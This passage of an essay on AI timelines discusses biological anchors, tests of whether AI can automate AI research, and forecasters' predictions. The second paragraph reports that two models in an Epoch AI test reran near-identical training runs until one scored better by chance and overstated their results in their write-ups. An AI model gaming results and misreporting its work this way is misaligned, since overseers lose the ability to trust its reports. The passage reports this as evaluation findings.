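If AI systems can do research, the discovery might come much sooner than the history of the field suggests. In the most direct test, a project at Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, which neither model had seen, a language model teaches itself from its own previous mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

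On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% at equal running time, because its method slowed training. It apparently copied older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and successful the results were. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data.

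The human method is a fairly modest change to existing training. A learner that works like a child's brain would be a far bigger change, so this result is evidence that the models of mid-2026 weren't going to invent such a learner by themselves. But the result comes from a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that the models did far better than those of a year before would have.

A second test gives a more optimistic result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. The tested model decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, does the programming. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

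The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert reaches a certain score after 20 hours of GPU time and a model reaches it after 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of frontier models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

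When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time in the same experiments and compared only the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration. The models' scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are improving much faster at reaching a good answer quickly than at reaching a better one, and the second ability matters more for finding an algorithm no human has found. The tasks also had a fixed problem and quick feedback, whereas a researcher looking for a new kind of learner has to decide which problem is worth solving and may not learn for months whether the choice was good.

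Models seem to be weak at that kind of judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers rated none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

#### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Experiments like these test models working alone. The date may depend instead on how much models help people, and the evidence points to a large effect. METR spent months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*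 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of this.

Cotra takes the finding very seriously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be getting:

1. If physical compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
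2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Alexander's growth rates support the first step. Physical compute adds 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.48, for a total of 1.03. Doubling that total through algorithms alone would require them to add 1.5 a year, which is 3.2 times as much as they add now.

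If progress in every area ran at twice its old pace from now on, and all of it carried over to a search for learners, the formula's date for the evolution anchor would move from 2037–38 to about 2032. Cotra considers a speed-up that compounds, which would naively lead to superintelligence within a year.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that extra compute for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. A more basic objection is that faster AI research may not lead to superintelligence. Progress may depend on data from fields outside AI, which nobody can collect faster by writing better code.

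A similar doubt applies to the lifetime anchor. Anthropic's researchers are getting faster at improving language models, where they already have benchmarks, tools and a long list of things to try. Sutton and Byrnes think the important discovery lies outside language models. An AI that makes programming ten times faster would certainly help their groups with the engineering that follows a discovery. While a group still lacks the right idea, faster programming lets it test more wrong ones. Testing wrong ideas quickly is a large part of research, so I think AI will shorten the search, but the evidence so far doesn't show by how much.

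### What forecasters expect

Forecasts have moved a lot since 2020, and few of the recent ones depend on biology.

Cotra's original median was in the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Davidson added self-improvement, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. All of these dates depend on the anchors, but the lifetime and evolution anchors together had only 15% of the weight.

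Sutton has put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, that implies a one-in-three chance over the following decade, or about 4% a year. This rate looks like a judgement about how often fundamental discoveries happen, which is the right sort of estimate for someone who thinks the algorithm is missing. The 25% chance by 2030 is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's delay, however. If a new learner needed three years of engineering and one of training, it would have to appear by the end of 2026 for AGI to exist by the end of 2030, and Oak Lab opened only in July.

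In a debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil, who worked on the energy version of the evolution estimate, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Sutton's median is also 2040, but the two disagree about what has to happen first. Erdil may expect AGI somewhat earlier than 2040, because automating all work takes longer than building one AGI.

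Patel changed his mind the same month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and to reach superintelligence by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports the 2030 forecast. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. His new forecast is consistent with his complaint that models learn inefficiently, because he can expect automated researchers to fix that. But progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the search for a new learner, because a program can check every answer there.

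The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes a detailed model of AI progress. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group roughly defines this as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected such an AI in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year.

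The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) keeps Cotra's idea that some amount of effective compute is enough, but sets the amount without any biology. It estimates the amount from how much AI speeds up programmers, how fast AI companies' revenue is growing, and the length of the tasks that AI models can finish. Small changes to these inputs still matter. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's assumption about how fast AI models improve at choosing experiments with their own trend, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

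| Forecaster | Forecast | Does it rest on an anchor? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI in the 2050s (median) | Yes, on all six |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI in 2043 (median) | Yes, plus self-improvement |
| Crox, 2025 | AGI in 2030, using Davidson's model | Yes, with new growth rates |
| Sutton | Human-level AI: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | No |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation in 2040 (median) | No |
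| Patel, 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | No, on measured progress |

People who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate over the last five years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts covering 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had expected too much, and only slightly. This is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for language models, but it is very little evidence about Sutton's route, because that depends on an algorithm that doesn't exist and nobody has yet been able to score forecasts about it.

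### Can a biological estimate date a discovery?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, objected in 2021 that Cotra's whole method was unsound. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that forecasters can't use the amount in a brain to predict when people will work out how to build AI. He gave the example of Moravec, who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's computing speed to predict human-equivalent supercomputers by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed roughly on time, but nobody knew how to program them to match human intelligence.

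Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. His argument doesn't require knowing what the better methods are.

Karnofsky had already answered such sceptics, without naming Yudkowsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He concedes most of their premises, agreeing that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way the report imagines, that compute probably isn't the only obstacle, and that an idea from neuroscience could make AI arrive much earlier. He uses the anchors only to decide which probabilities are reasonable. By 2060, on Cotra's figures, companies could afford nearly any training run that seems necessary and would have had 40 years to solve everything else, so he would be mildly surprised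 if they hadn't built transformative AI by then. By 2100 they could even afford to repeat evolution's computation.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach mostly worked. As she expected, progress has been smooth and compute has driven it, and correcting the growth rate alone gives a forecast close to what many experts now believe. Yudkowsky's reasoning that AGI would come before the 2050s, by one route or another, also looks right to Alexander. But he thinks the existing route sped up, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared.

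Critics of the review reply that it is too kind to Cotra. One objection is that models now improve partly by spending more computation on each answer, the sort of change Yudkowsky said would spoil the calculation. Alexander agrees that this bends the trend, but thinks the bend is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The more damaging objection is that Cotra's spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, depending mostly on the judgements people put into it. Kokotajlo recalls going through it soon after she published it, replacing the numbers he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030.

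Kokotajlo replies that the spreadsheet changed his own judgement, which seems a fair defence. A model can help show which inputs matter, and Cotra's did, though not quite soon enough. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the result might depend heavily on a guess about algorithms. Hobbhahn, who also thought algorithms would improve faster, complained that the forecast was too confident because Cotra had used single numbers for such inputs instead of ranges. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

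That problem carried over to Karnofsky's bounds. He wrote in 2021 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. Patel and the whole AI Futures Project now put it well above 50%, for reasons he could not have known then, but his range should have allowed for them.

The two sides are partly talking about different routes. Karnofsky has the stronger argument for language models, since their abilities have improved fairly steadily with compute, and a forecaster with good growth rates could have predicted roughly where they would be. Yudkowsky is right about the lifetime anchor. Its compute requirement was met years ago, so it no longer sets an earliest date, and it never set a latest one. It is a reason to think the discovery could be enough, but it can't be used to predict when somebody will make it.

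The evolution anchor was supposed to supply the upper bound. Karnofsky's figure for 2100 relies partly on people being able to repeat natural selection by then if other approaches fail. That would be infeasible at 10^41 physical FLOP, because even perfectly efficient conventional chips would need centuries of the world's present electricity. It would probably be feasible if better algorithms reduced the compute needed by Cotra's five orders of magnitude. The fallback therefore also depends on new discoveries, though these seem much easier than working out how a child's brain learns.
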